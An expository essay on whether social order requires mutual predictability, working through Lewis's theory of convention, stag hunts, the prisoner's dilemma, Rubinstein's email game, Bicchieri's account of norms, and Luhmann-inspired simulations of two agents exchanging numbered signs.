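# Mutual predictability, social order and diverging minds

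## What do social order, mutual predictability and diverging minds mean?

Social order is a lasting pattern of conduct in a group. Drivers keep to one side of the road, shoppers queue, and borrowers mostly repay, and the pattern continues even as the people taking part change. Philosophers and social scientists have long asked what sustains such patterns. A common answer is mutual predictability, meaning that each person can forecast the others' relevant behaviour well enough to choose their own. David Hume held a strong form of this view in the eighteenth century. Conventions are regularities that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Hume thought that people could not coordinate unless they all knew what behaviour to expect from one another, and that their conventions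 would disappear without this knowledge.

People usually predict one another by relying on their similarities. A driver can guess what an oncoming driver will notice and fear because the two have similar eyes, bodies and training. Guessing is harder when the other party is a small child, an animal or an artificial agent. Some theorists think social order depends on this similarity, while others think rules, incentives or habit can produce order among agents who have little in common. Part of their disagreement is about the meaning of words, mainly "order".

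### Two kinds of order

In *The Cement of Society*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1989) distinguished two kinds of social order, one of stable, regular, predictable behaviour and the other of cooperative behaviour. In the *Introduction* to the online edition, Elster (2010) illustrates the lack of predictability with Macbeth's view of life as "a tale told by an idiot", and the lack of cooperation with Thomas Hobbes's nasty and brutish state of nature. He does not equate the two kinds of order with the economists' concepts of equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, and Pareto optimality, where no change would help one person without hurting another. He argues that social norms can make people predictable outside equilibrium, and that cooperation can leave people worse off than they might have been.

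People's conduct can be regular without cooperation. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined a population in which everyone tries to kill any other person he meets, or flees on sight. Their conduct would be perfectly regular, but nobody could collaborate. Feuds are a more realistic case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class on Elster* describes a norm of answering insults with unforgiving retaliation. Insults may become rarer because everyone knows what will follow, but the first one ends cooperation. The offender may as well insult as strongly as possible, since the vengeance will be the same however strong the insult.

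People can also cooperate without predicting each other, though this is rarer. The same course notes discuss "everyday Kantians", who contribute to a common project whatever the others do, because they think it would be good if everyone contributed. It is doubtful that a lasting order could rest on such people alone, but they show that cooperation is not just a higher degree of predictability.

Coordination means matching one's action to others' when all gain from the match, whereas cooperation means acting for a joint benefit when each would gain by not doing so. Van Tiel and Geurts (2022), in *Conventions, coordination, and arbitrariness*, define cooperation more broadly as coordinated action towards a joint goal, so that even two chess players cooperate in producing a winner. The narrower sense is worth keeping because forecasting what others will do plays a quite different role in coordination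 than in cooperation.

### What a correct forecast is worth

Van Tiel and Geurts give the example of two drivers approaching each other on the same road. In each cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks that B will keep left with probability p. Keeping left is then worth p to A and keeping right is worth 1 − p, so A should keep left whenever p is above one half. If both drivers forecast each other's choice correctly, each gets 1 and the problem is solved.

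A forecast only slightly better than a coin toss is enough here, because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A stag hunt, in which two hunters can either catch a stag together or hunt hares separately, can require a more accurate forecast. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which each hunter gains 1 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1.2, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 0. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, the expected payoff from hunting stag is p − 1.2(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above about 55 per cent. If the loss from hunting stag alone rises to 9, the hunter must be more than 90 per cent sure of the partner. What counts as forecasting "well enough" therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be.

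It is less obvious how A can predict what B will do. A rational B keeps left if he expects A to keep left, and right if he expects A to keep right, so A can't predict B's choice from his rationality alone. Each person's choice depends on the other's, a problem that sociologists call double contingency. A convention solves this problem because, in the philosopher David Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to conform.

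The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example of the dilemma in which Bill has a blue cap, Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide separately whether to give their cap away or keep it. Suppose each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
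| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping earns him 1 more in both cases, so he should keep however likely Rose is to give. The same holds for Rose. Each can predict correctly and with full confidence that the other will keep, but both end up with 1 when they could have had 2 by giving. Mutual predictability is therefore not sufficient for cooperation.

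A correct forecast can even prevent the exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lopsided variant. In this example, Rose would now gladly give her cap if Bill gave his, but Bill would still do better by keeping his. Rose foresees this and keeps hers too. Hume told a similar story about two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once she has helped him. She doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and part of each harvest rots.

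When the same people meet repeatedly, prediction starts to matter for cooperation too. Each needs to forecast the other's policy, meaning how the other will respond to different actions. Dafoe and colleagues argue that sustaining cooperation takes some understanding of the other's strategy, because an agent has to judge whether cooperating will benefit it and defecting will not. The tit-for-tat strategy is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move, and they count it as a strength that a partner can easily recognize this. So predictability may be necessary for lasting cooperation, though it far from guarantees it.

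### A ladder of predictability

To call a group predictable is to leave open who predicts what. The possibilities form a rough ladder.

At the lowest level, an outside observer forecasts the group's average. A traffic engineer may know how many cars will cross a bridge on Monday without knowing what any one driver will do, and the drivers don't need her forecast. Hayek pointed out that order at this level can vary in two ways, since an observer may be able to predict a few features with great confidence or many features with only fair certainty. None of this is mutual predictability. Mutual predictability can also exist without an outsider being able to predict anything, as when two old friends understand each other very well but onlookers can't tell what either will do.

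At the next level, one agent predicts another, and sometimes that is enough for them to coordinate. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing a problem to work on. The first strictly prefers a particular problem whatever the second does, and the second is happy with either problem as long as they work together, so only the second has to predict the other's choice.

On the third rung, each person predicts what the other will do, as the two drivers must. On the fourth, each also predicts the other's predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store. It doesn't help the husband to work out where his wife would most like to be if she is working out where he will look. Each needs to work out what the other expects him or her to do. In the encyclopedia's version, they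 both love cappuccino, so both go to the coffee bar. The bar is a focal point, an option that people choose without talking because it stands out to all of them.

In principle, there is no limit to the levels of knowledge people can have about what others know. If every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, each may still think that only she knows it. Once somebody says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Philosophers call this common knowledge. Dafoe and colleagues think that requiring endless levels is probably too strict for people and suggest that two or three may be enough in practice, though they cite evidence that people can manage at least seven.

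Adding levels of mutual knowledge does not always help people cooperate. Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. If each knows the number, knows that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds, they can reason backwards from the last round and will defect in the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that with fewer levels, this reasoning cannot reach all the way back to the first round, so the players can still cooperate.

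### Predicting conduct and understanding minds

Mindreading is explaining or predicting a person's behaviour by working out their beliefs and desires. It is one of several ways to predict behaviour, and some of the others require no view of the person's mind. A commuter who has seen a neighbour leave at eight every morning can predict that the neighbour will leave at eight tomorrow without knowing anything about his job, his marriage or his reasons.

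Understanding other minds matters most for predicting behaviour in situations that past experience doesn't cover. In principle, people need only be able to predict each other's behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues concede that agents who sufficiently understood each other's strategies could find and sustain any feasible cooperative arrangement, but they object that strategies are hard to learn in practice. A strategy covers every situation that might arise, including those that never have, and nobody can observe it directly. People may also have reason to misrepresent it. A record of when a neighbour leaves home won't show what he will do on the morning his car won't start, but someone who knows what he wants and believes can make a decent guess.

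At the other extreme, an agent may act as if it had made a forecast when it has not. Van Tiel and Geurts describe models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which signalling conventions arise because successful habits spread, among creatures that do no strategic reasoning and attribute no mental states to each other. Dafoe and colleagues are willing to call this "implicit" prediction. That usage is reasonable, but it affects the claim that order requires prediction.

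### Three versions of the necessity claim

The claim comes in at least three strengths, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

Hume makes the strict claim that there is no social order without mutual prediction. One clear case of a lasting pattern among agents who do not predict each other would refute it. Markets already cast some doubt on it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* notes, they bring together people who need not share a language or know that the others exist.

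According to the flexibility version, agents can keep up an old pattern through habit or selection, but they need mutual prediction to change it or start a new one. Dafoe and colleagues offer some support for this, arguing that moving to a new cooperative arrangement is often harder than maintaining an existing one, because the parties have no experience of the new arrangement and must either imagine it jointly or reach it by chance. Evidence against the flexibility version would have to show that agents who cannot predict each other can still adjust together when circumstances change.

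In the cost version, mutual prediction only makes order easier to maintain. Groups without it could get by with more fences, penalties, referees and collisions. This version is the hardest of the three to refute and the least interesting, though if the extra burden were large enough, it would differ little from the strict version in practice.

Hayek, in a passage that Barry (1982) quotes, defines order as a state of affairs in which acquaintance with one part lets us "form correct expectations concerning the rest". This makes order require predictability by definition, so we learn nothing about societies from it. Even then, the definition gives us only the weakest kind of predictability, which is predictability to someone who studies the pattern. It does not follow that the people inside the pattern can predict one another. Defining "prediction" too broadly causes a similar problem. If every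 well-adapted habit counts as an implicit forecast, the strict version of the claim that order requires prediction becomes nearly impossible to test. That version has content only if order means a lasting pattern of conduct and prediction means something that an agent could lack while the pattern goes on.

### How minds can differ

Minds differ most obviously in their goals. They also differ in what they perceive. A pedestrian who never noticed the red light holds up motorists who all saw it. Even agents who perceive the same things can differ in salience, which is what stands out to them. The couple in the department store meet because coffee stands out to both of them, but a husband indifferent to coffee might see the same floor plan and wait by the exit. Minds also differ in their concepts. An agent with no concept of debt will not foresee that a lender expects anything back.

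Memory matters for anything that relies on a shared past. An agent that starts every meeting with no record of the last one cannot use tit-for-tat. When agents differ in speed, one can change a situation several times while the other is still forecasting it. Some minds, unlike human ones so far, can exist in many copies, which makes it unclear who has earned a reputation or who is bound by a promise. An agent's senses, concepts, memory, speed and continuity over time together determine its modality of mind, or its way of having a mind. Its subjectivity is how the world appears to it: what it notices, what matters to it and how it sees itself.

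People's behaviour may stay predictable even when their minds differ greatly. A driver who cannot tell red from green can go by position and stop when the top lamp is lit. Other drivers can still rely on him to stop, even though he sees the lights differently.

Similarity also doesn't guarantee coordination. Van Tiel and Geurts recount Lewis's example of telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, which used to cut off after three minutes. The parties couldn't reconnect if both rang back or both waited. Two exact copies of one mind, reasoning from the same information, would make the same choice every time and never reconnect. The residents solved the problem by having the original caller ring back, which worked because it gave the two parties different roles.

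Hayek's account gives some support to both sides of the dispute about unlike minds. He wrote that people obey some rules because they perceive their surroundings in a similar way, others because they share a tradition, and others only because someone makes them. Very different minds would lack the first reason and might lack the second. But Hayek also thought that very limited similarity of behaviour might be enough for social order, provided that everyone's responses agreed in certain abstract respects. He added that when intellects begin to differ significantly, people have to put their rules into words, teach them and correct those who stray. On this view, an order needs more explicit rule-making as minds diverge, but does not necessarily break down. However, Hayek was considering differences among humans, who mostly keep their memories from one day to the next, act at roughly the same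 speed and exist in one copy each.

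## Why would a convention require people to predict one another?

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most careful defence of Hume's view that conventions rest on mutual expectations. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis answered W. V. Quine, who doubted that conventions could govern language at all. Conventions look like agreements, and people would have needed a language to make the first agreement about words. Lewis replied that an agreement helps people coordinate by changing what they expect of one another. Two friends who arrange to meet at noon will both turn up even if each has said it isn't a promise, because each expects the other to be there. They would coordinate just as well if something other than an agreement gave them the same expectations.

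Lewis credited much of this to Hume and Schelling. Hume had described two men who row a boat in a common rhythm without promising each other anything, each rowing at the pace he expects of the other. Schelling had described focal points and studied games in which the players' interests coincide.

### The argument in steps

Lewis's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People repeatedly face a situation in which at least two combinations of actions would suit them all, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right.
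2. The best action for each person depends on what the others do.
3. Anyone who chooses by reasoning therefore needs an expectation about the others' actions. It isn't enough to know the situation and to know that everyone is rational.
4. Precedent can supply the expectation. A combination that worked last time stands out from the rest, and people expect one another to repeat it.
5. People who act on this expectation conform to the precedent. Their conformity gives everyone more reason to expect the same next time.

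People need expectations about one another because of the kind of situation Lewis picked. He left out cases in which each person has one best action whatever the others do, because nobody in them has to predict anything. He also left out cases of serious conflict. In an ordinary equilibrium, nobody would have done better by acting differently themselves. Lewis also requires that nobody would have done better if any one other person had acted differently. He imagines a party where all the guests dress alike, but some of them, though content with their own clothes, wish a few others had dressed badly so they could sneer at them. Lewis doesn't count this uniform dress as a convention. His argument is therefore about coordination, and it doesn't carry over to cooperation without further premises.

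Forming the expectation can require working out what the other person expects, as it did for the couple in the department store. Lewis calls this replicating the other's reasoning, and he stresses that it all happens in one person's head. He thought people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth order and seldom need to, since experience usually supplies the simple ones directly. A motorist who has driven all over the United States and seen cars keep only to the right will expect the next car to do the same. He can also infer that its driver has seen much the same and expects the same of him, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars.

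### What common knowledge adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Lewis's refined definition of a convention. A regularity is a convention in a group facing a recurring situation if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that the last person conform if all the others do. There must be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer the last person to follow if all the others followed it. All this must be common knowledge in the group. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow some exceptions.

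It is not obvious why he needed the clause about common knowledge. Consider a town where every driver keeps right because he expects the others to, but wrongly believes that they do so from blind habit and would carry on whatever happened. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, and traffic flows. Then the council announces that from Monday everyone should drive on the left. Each driver thinks the others will ignore the announcement, so he ignores it too. If the drivers had understood one another's reasons, they could have foreseen that the others would be watching for a signal to switch, and they could have switched together. Common knowledge matters to these drivers mainly when they want to change sides, which fits the flexibility version of the necessity claim better than the strict one.

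Critics have found the requirement far too demanding. Bickhard (2008), in *Social Ontology as Convention*, objects that nobody explicitly holds an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, least of all infants and pets, with whom people seem to have genuine social relationships. Van Tiel and Geurts answer that Lewis never asked for such a hierarchy. He defined common knowledge by what people have reason to believe, and a man can have reason to believe that his house is on fire without the thought ever occurring to him. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but it helps less in explaining what people do, since a belief that somebody has reason to hold but has never formed can't guide his choice.

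### How much confidence is enough?

People are never completely sure of one another, so Lewis asks how sure they have to be. The stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, shows that a small difference in confidence can change a person's best choice. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt stag together, a hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

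| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to A and hunting hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only if p is above 3/4. If A's confidence falls from 76 to 74 per cent, the value of hunting stag falls from 3.04 to 2.96 and A switches to hare, even though the stag is as big as before and both hunters still want it.

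The loss can also reinforce itself. If B learns that A's confidence has slipped to 74 per cent, B knows that A will hunt hare, so B has no reason to wait for the stag. After a few days of this, precedent favours hunting hare. Lewis was willing to call hare hunting a convention too, though a poor one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller disagrees, because a hare hunter doesn't care whether the other hunter hunts hare too. With the payoffs above, Miller seems right if we apply the definition literally. Whether or not it is a convention, hare hunting can last, and the hunters can predict each other perfectly while each gets 3 instead of 4.

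In larger groups, each member needs much more confidence in the others. If a hunt needs ten people and fails when even one deserts, each hunter must believe there is more than a 3/4 chance that the other nine will all stay. If the others decide independently, that means being about 97 per cent sure of each. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will share his fortune among a thousand men if they all send him $10, but will keep whatever arrives if even one does not. Lewis says he would keep his own $10. That looks wise, because even if each of the other 999 were 99 per cent certain to pay, the chance that they all would is about 1 in 23,000.

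How confident a person must be in the others can also depend on which wrong action they are likely to take. In one of Lewis's examples, a player needs anything from 50 to about 95 per cent confidence in her partner.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) devised a case in which two people can confirm a plan any number of times and still not dare to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the players Lizzi and Joanna and assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to the two possible states of the world. The story and payoffs here are simpler than Rubinstein's, but the reasoning is the same.

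Lizzi and Joanna may climb a mountain tomorrow. The chance of a storm is 0.51 and of clear weather 0.49. If both climb in clear weather, each gains 2. Anyone who climbs alone or in a storm loses 4, and anyone who stays at home gets 0. Only Lizzi sees the forecast. If it is clear, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, which confirms receipt. Lizzi's then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 per cent chance of going missing, and the exchange ends when one does. Each woman then sees how many emails her own computer has sent and decides whether to climb.

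- Lizzi's screen shows 0. She knows that there will be a storm and stays at home.
- Joanna's screen shows 0. Either there will be a storm, which has a probability of 0.51, or the weather is clear and Lizzi's first email went missing, which has a probability of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. A storm is about 99 per cent likely, so Joanna stays at home.
- Lizzi's screen shows 1. She knows that the weather is clear but has had no confirmation. Either her email went missing (0.01), or it arrived and Joanna's reply went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is slightly more likely that her own email went missing, in which case Joanna's screen shows 0 and Joanna stays at home. The chance that Joanna will climb is therefore below one half. Lizzi would need it to be above two thirds, so she stays at home.
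- Joanna's screen shows 1. She knows that the weather is clear, but her confirmation has gone unanswered. It is slightly more likely that it never arrived, which would leave Lizzi's screen at 1 and Lizzi at home. Joanna stays at home too.

The same reasoning works for any number on the screen. On a clear day, the computers send an average of a hundred emails before one goes missing, and each email that arrives adds a level to what the women know about each other's knowledge. But the sender of the last email can't tell whether it arrived. The good weather never becomes common knowledge, and two perfectly rational climbers who each believe the other is perfectly rational too always stay home.

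It is hard to believe that two friends would stay at home after twenty confirmations. The women would do better with less information. Suppose they switch off the confirmations, so that on a clear day Lizzi's computer sends one email, and she is 99 per cent sure that it arrived. If Joanna climbs whenever she gets it, Lizzi's expected payoff from climbing is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so she should climb. They will get up the mountain on 99 clear days out of 100. The confirmations ruin this plan because Lizzi, on seeing no reply, has a specific reason to fear that Joanna never heard. But that fear would stop them after twenty emails only if each woman treated twenty emails as importantly different from twenty-one and followed the reasoning all the way down to zero. People who give up after three or four levels would regard the matter as settled and go, so limited reasoning helps them, as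 it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Theorists disagree about how much Rubinstein's result matters. *Faulty Communication* finds that it still holds when the messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players, if they never all meet at once. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate without anything close to common knowledge, as long as few enough messages fail. In Lizzi's case, if a mediator emails both women and each email has a 1 per cent chance of failing, whoever gets one is 99 per cent sure that the other did too.

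In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) partly blames an unnecessary simplifying assumption in the email game. He also points out that, on the standard formal account, almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. Since large societies do have conventions, this is strong evidence against requiring common knowledge for a convention. Reasoning agents do need enough confidence in what the others will do, and the stag hunt can be used to calculate how much.

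### Expecting conformity and believing in a duty

Lewis's argument covers coordination. To extend it to cooperation, we need some reason why correctly predicting each other would stop people from exploiting each other. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) suggests that social norms provide one. She thinks most people are willing to follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). When both conditions hold, the norm turns a mixed-motive game into a coordination game.

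The exchange of caps shows how this could work. In the original game, Bill did better to keep his cap whatever Rose did. Suppose he now accepts a norm of fair exchange, and that the thought of having cheated an honest partner would reduce the value of having both caps from 3 to 1. If Rose keeps her cap, he cheats nobody by keeping his, which is still worth 1 to him. Giving is therefore worth 2 to him if Rose gives and 0 if she doesn't, while keeping is worth 1 either way, so he should give if he thinks she is more than 50 per cent likely to give. The norm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which Bill's best choice depends on what he expects Rose to do.

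If Rose accepts the norm too, she faces the same choice. Suppose she hears that Bill has cheated two other people this week, and she puts the chance that he will give at 40 per cent. Giving is then worth 0.8 to her and keeping is worth 1, so she keeps her cap. She hasn't changed her mind about fairness, and she may still believe that Bill and everyone else think she ought to give. The norm has collapsed between them because she no longer expects him to follow it. Bicchieri's account of corruption is similar. Many people may condemn bribery, and the law may forbid it, but if bribes are common, we can't predict from a person's disapproval that he won't pay one.

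Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested whether people are influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they believe others think is right when the two conflict. They used dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, and they manipulated the dividers' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. What people expected other dividers to do predicted their own choices. Once the researchers had allowed for that, beliefs about what other dividers thought right had no significant effect. This is good evidence that expectations about behaviour matter more, although it comes from one kind of laboratory game and doesn't show that normative expectations never matter. Other dividers' choices didn't affect how much money anyone in the game could keep, so the participants weren't protecting themselves from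 exploitation. They seem to have been less willing to be fair when they thought that others were not.

Even when both expectations are in place, people may not cooperate. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and of returning favours. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and be owed a favour, and they hunted alone to avoid sharing the catch. They knew what their neighbours would expect of them and used that knowledge to avoid being asked.

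### Where the argument stops

Lewis's argument applies to agents who choose by reasoning. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, contrast them with honeybees, which signal the direction and distance of nectar by dancing. A different dance could have worked, and different species do seem to dance differently, but an individual bee may have little choice about which dance it performs. It needs no expectations about other bees. Lewis says that a child who conforms without any reason is not a party to the convention. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and the psychologist Dale Barr argue that ordinary human conventions don't require such reasoning either.

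Human beings also follow most rules without stopping to think. The argument can still apply to this behaviour, because Bicchieri treats an expectation as a disposition, which may show only when someone disappoints it. Suppose a person who always tells the truth found that everybody else lied. If he would then stop telling the truth, he had been relying on the others, though he may never have noticed. Bicchieri would brush her teeth whatever others did, so that habit involves no expectation. This test lets us separate expectation from mere habit, so we don't have to count every useful habit as a forecast.

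The argument doesn't require agents to have the same kind of mind. Reasoning agents need expectations about behaviour, and they can often get these from a record of what others have done. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, describe empirical expectations as beliefs about conduct and normative expectations as beliefs about what others believe. In the dictator games, empirical expectations were the ones that predicted choices. Replicating someone's reasoning requires knowing what they believe and want, which is easier when they resemble oneself, but Lewis treats replication as only one source of expectations. In fictitious play, a learning model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player counts how often the others have taken each action and chooses the best reply to those frequencies. The players know nothing of one another's payoffs and don't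 consider whether the others are rational.

People following a convention do have to draw the same lesson from the past. Suppose that Rose phoned Bill yesterday, the line dropped, and Rose rang back. Today Bill phones Rose and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that Rose should ring back, or that the original caller should, who is now Bill. Lewis admits that every precedent allows innumerable readings, and that precedents would be worthless if people did not mostly notice the same similarities. The economist Robert Sugden raises this problem for models of learning in general. Before two players can learn to coordinate from experience, they must already agree on which patterns in that experience will continue, and reaching that agreement is itself a coordination problem.

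More examples help, because calls started by different people would leave fewer natural ways to interpret the rule. Being told the rule also helps, and some new residents of Oberlin learned what to do about dropped calls that way. Two agents with very different senses, memories or desires could therefore share a convention, as long as they extend it in the same way to the cases they meet.

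## Can strangers build order out of expectations alone?

A shared culture would explain why people draw the same lesson from a precedent. In *Interaction*, an encyclopedia entry by Parsons, Swanson and colleagues, the sociologist Talcott Parsons argues that stable interaction is impossible without a shared culture. He starts from the difference between dealing with things and dealing with people. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, gets what he wants if he understands his surroundings and handles them well. Once he has company, he faces double contingency, because the result also depends on another person's choices, which depend on his.

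Vanderstraeten, in *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency*, points out that neither person can commit to a course of action until the other has, and that both know this. Two strangers with nothing else to guide them might therefore never act.

### Where would a shared culture come from?

Parsons's solution is a set of norms that both people already hold, which mark some actions as desirable and others as undesirable. He models these norms on language. English speakers follow the rules of English because otherwise nobody would understand them. People follow norms partly because others reward conformity and punish deviation, and partly because they absorb the norms of their society and come to think it right to follow them.

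Parsons also goes too far in claiming that game theory has proved that a complex system of self-interested agents can't be stable without rules. Lewis's hare hunters are self-interested and follow no norm, yet neither has a reason to change what he does.

The main objection to Parsons is that his solution presupposes the order it should explain. Dittrich, Kron and Banzhaf (2003), in *On the Scalability of Social Order*, ask how a shared system of symbols could have developed before there was any social order. If two people need shared symbols before they can interact stably, so did their ancestors, and it is hard to see how the first symbols could have arisen. Parsons admits that an isolated pair "can never generate the ramified common culture" they need, and says that people always draw on a wider culture with a long history. That fairly describes a customer and a shopkeeper meeting for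 the first time, since both already know what money is. But it doesn't explain order in general, because it leaves open how the wider society became ordered. Quine's objection to conventions of language had the same form, and Lewis answered it by appealing to precedent.

Parsons's solution also relies on people being alike. *Mutual Redundancies in Inter-human Communication Systems* (2013) describes double contingency as one person expecting another to have expectations similar to his own. That assumption is usually right within a culture but can fail badly outside it, as when a visitor looks away to be polite and his host's culture considers this an insult.

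### Luhmann's answer

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that strangers could build order without a prior consensus if they had time. In his account, they are black boxes to each other. One of them tries something small, such as a glance or a gesture. The other responds, and the response narrows down what can sensibly come next. After a while they have a history that each can use to form expectations, and even an accidental first gesture can serve as a precedent.

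Luhmann didn't think that expectations about actions were enough. *Expectation-driven interaction* (Barber, Blanchard and colleagues, 2018) quotes him on the need for expectations about each other's expectations, like those of the couple in the department store. The paper's example is two business partners who meet in the morning. Each expects a "good morning" and knows that the other expects one from him. If they quarrelled last time, each is less sure that the other will answer.

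Luhmann's account still includes some assumption of likeness. According to Barber and colleagues, each person in his account assumes that both belong to the same general world of meaning, since otherwise neither would expect to communicate anything. This requirement is weaker than Parsons's, because the assumption could be largely false and the two could still keep interacting as long as each new move made some sense as a reply to the last.

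### Two agents with numbered signs

Dittrich and colleagues simulated part of Luhmann's account on a computer. Two agents, A and B, each hold up a sign with a number from 1 to N. They take turns looking at the other's sign and choosing a new number for their own. The numbers mean nothing at the start, and no combination is rewarded more than any other. Each agent has an ego memory of how it has responded to the other's signs and an alter memory of how the other has responded to its own.

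Suppose B is showing sign b, and A is considering whether to answer with sign a. A takes two things into account. One is how strongly B expects a, written EE(a|b). A estimates this from how often it has answered b with a before, because B was there to see it. The other is how predictable B's next reply would be, written EC(a). If x(i|a) is A's estimate of the probability that B will answer a with i, then

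EC(a) = 1 + Σᵢ x(i|a) · log x(i|a)

where the logarithm has base N. EC(a) is 0 if all N replies are equally likely and 1 if A is sure which one will come.

A combines these into a value V for each sign and then picks a sign at random with probability P. In slightly different symbols, this is how Lasarczyk and Kron (2005), in *Coordination in Scaling Actor Constellations*, write the rule:

V(a|b) = (1 − α) · EE(a|b) + α · EC(a) + ε

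P(a|b) = V(a|b)^γ / Σ꜀ V(c|b)^γ

The weight α runs from 0, where an agent only tries to meet the other's expectations, to 1, where it only tries to get predictable replies. The small constant ε keeps every sign possible. The exponent γ controls how random the choice is: at 0 the agent chooses completely at random, at 1 in proportion to the values, and at very high settings it always takes the sign with the highest value.

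Dittrich and colleagues work through the first moves of a two-sign game in which α is 0.5 and γ is 2. Both agents happen to start with sign 1.

1. A moves first. Its memory gives each possible answer a probability of 0.5, so it chooses at random and shows 1. The program adds a learning rate of 0.1 to the memory of answering 1 with 1. It then adds 0.005 to both possible answers, which makes old events fade, and rescales the two numbers so that they sum to 1. The memory of answering 1 with 1 is now 0.605/1.11, or about 0.545, and that of answering 1 with 2 is about 0.455. B's memory of A changes in the same way.
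2. B has never answered anything, so it has no idea which sign A expects. But B has seen once how A responds to a 1 and has never seen how A responds to a 2. This gives sign 1 a certainty of about 0.006 and sign 2 a certainty of 0. B therefore chooses 1 with a probability of about 51 per cent. Suppose that it does.
3. A is looking at a 1 again. It answered 1 with 1 last time, so it puts the probability that B expects a 1 at 0.545. Leaving out the small constant, sign 1 is worth 0.545/2 + 0.006/2, or about 0.275, and sign 2 is worth about 0.227. Squaring these values widens the gap, and A chooses 1 with a probability of about 59 per cent.

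A random choice has started to become a custom after three moves.

### What happened to the pairs

Dittrich and colleagues ran each setting at least 20 times, and pairs became orderly under a wide range of settings. Even with 300 signs to choose from, α at 0.5 and choices made in proportion to the values, a pair used only about 29 different signs in 50 moves, compared with about 46 for agents choosing at random. When chance had less influence, pairs used far fewer signs.

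When chance had a fairly large influence, agents who tried both to meet expectations and to make the future predictable were less certain what to do than agents who pursued either aim alone. Agents who only tried to meet expectations also ended up with a more predictable future than agents who tried to make it predictable.

One run with 64 signs shows how an order can form and break. At first the agents chose almost at random. By about step 400 each had settled on four signs, different ones for A and B, and both seemed sure what to do. This lasted about 1,500 steps until, near step 1950, B happened to show a sign it normally never used. A had almost no memory of how to answer it and responded more or less at random, which confused B in turn. The disorder lasted until about step 2200, when the agents settled into a new pattern with five signs each. That pattern survived smaller disturbances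 near steps 3200 and 3700. The agents had no way to ask what the odd sign meant, as people in their position probably would have.

It is doubtful whether the agents in this run expected anything. Dittrich and colleagues had set α to 0, so each agent tried only to meet the other's expectations, which it estimated from its own past responses. In practice, A responded to each sign by doing whatever it had usually done on seeing that sign before. Neither agent consulted its memory of the other. A's past behaviour is good evidence of what B would expect, since B saw it all, but B made no use of what it saw. Two habits that happened to fit together can entirely explain the order in this run.

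Barber and colleagues extended the model to agents with different dispositions. In one simulation, A knew signs 1 to 7 and B knew signs 5 to 11, and an agent who saw an unfamiliar sign answered at random. When the agents relied almost entirely on these fixed dispositions, their exchanges came to centre on signs 5, 6 and 7, which both knew. This suggests that agents with quite different repertoires can have a regular exchange using the signs they share. It doesn't show that they can learn to understand the other signs, because their dispositions never changed.

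Barber and colleagues also let agents prefer unpredictable replies. The uncertainty in the agents' memories changed sharply near the point where their preference switched from predictable replies to unpredictable ones. So Luhmann's process depends on what the strangers want as well as on their ability to remember.

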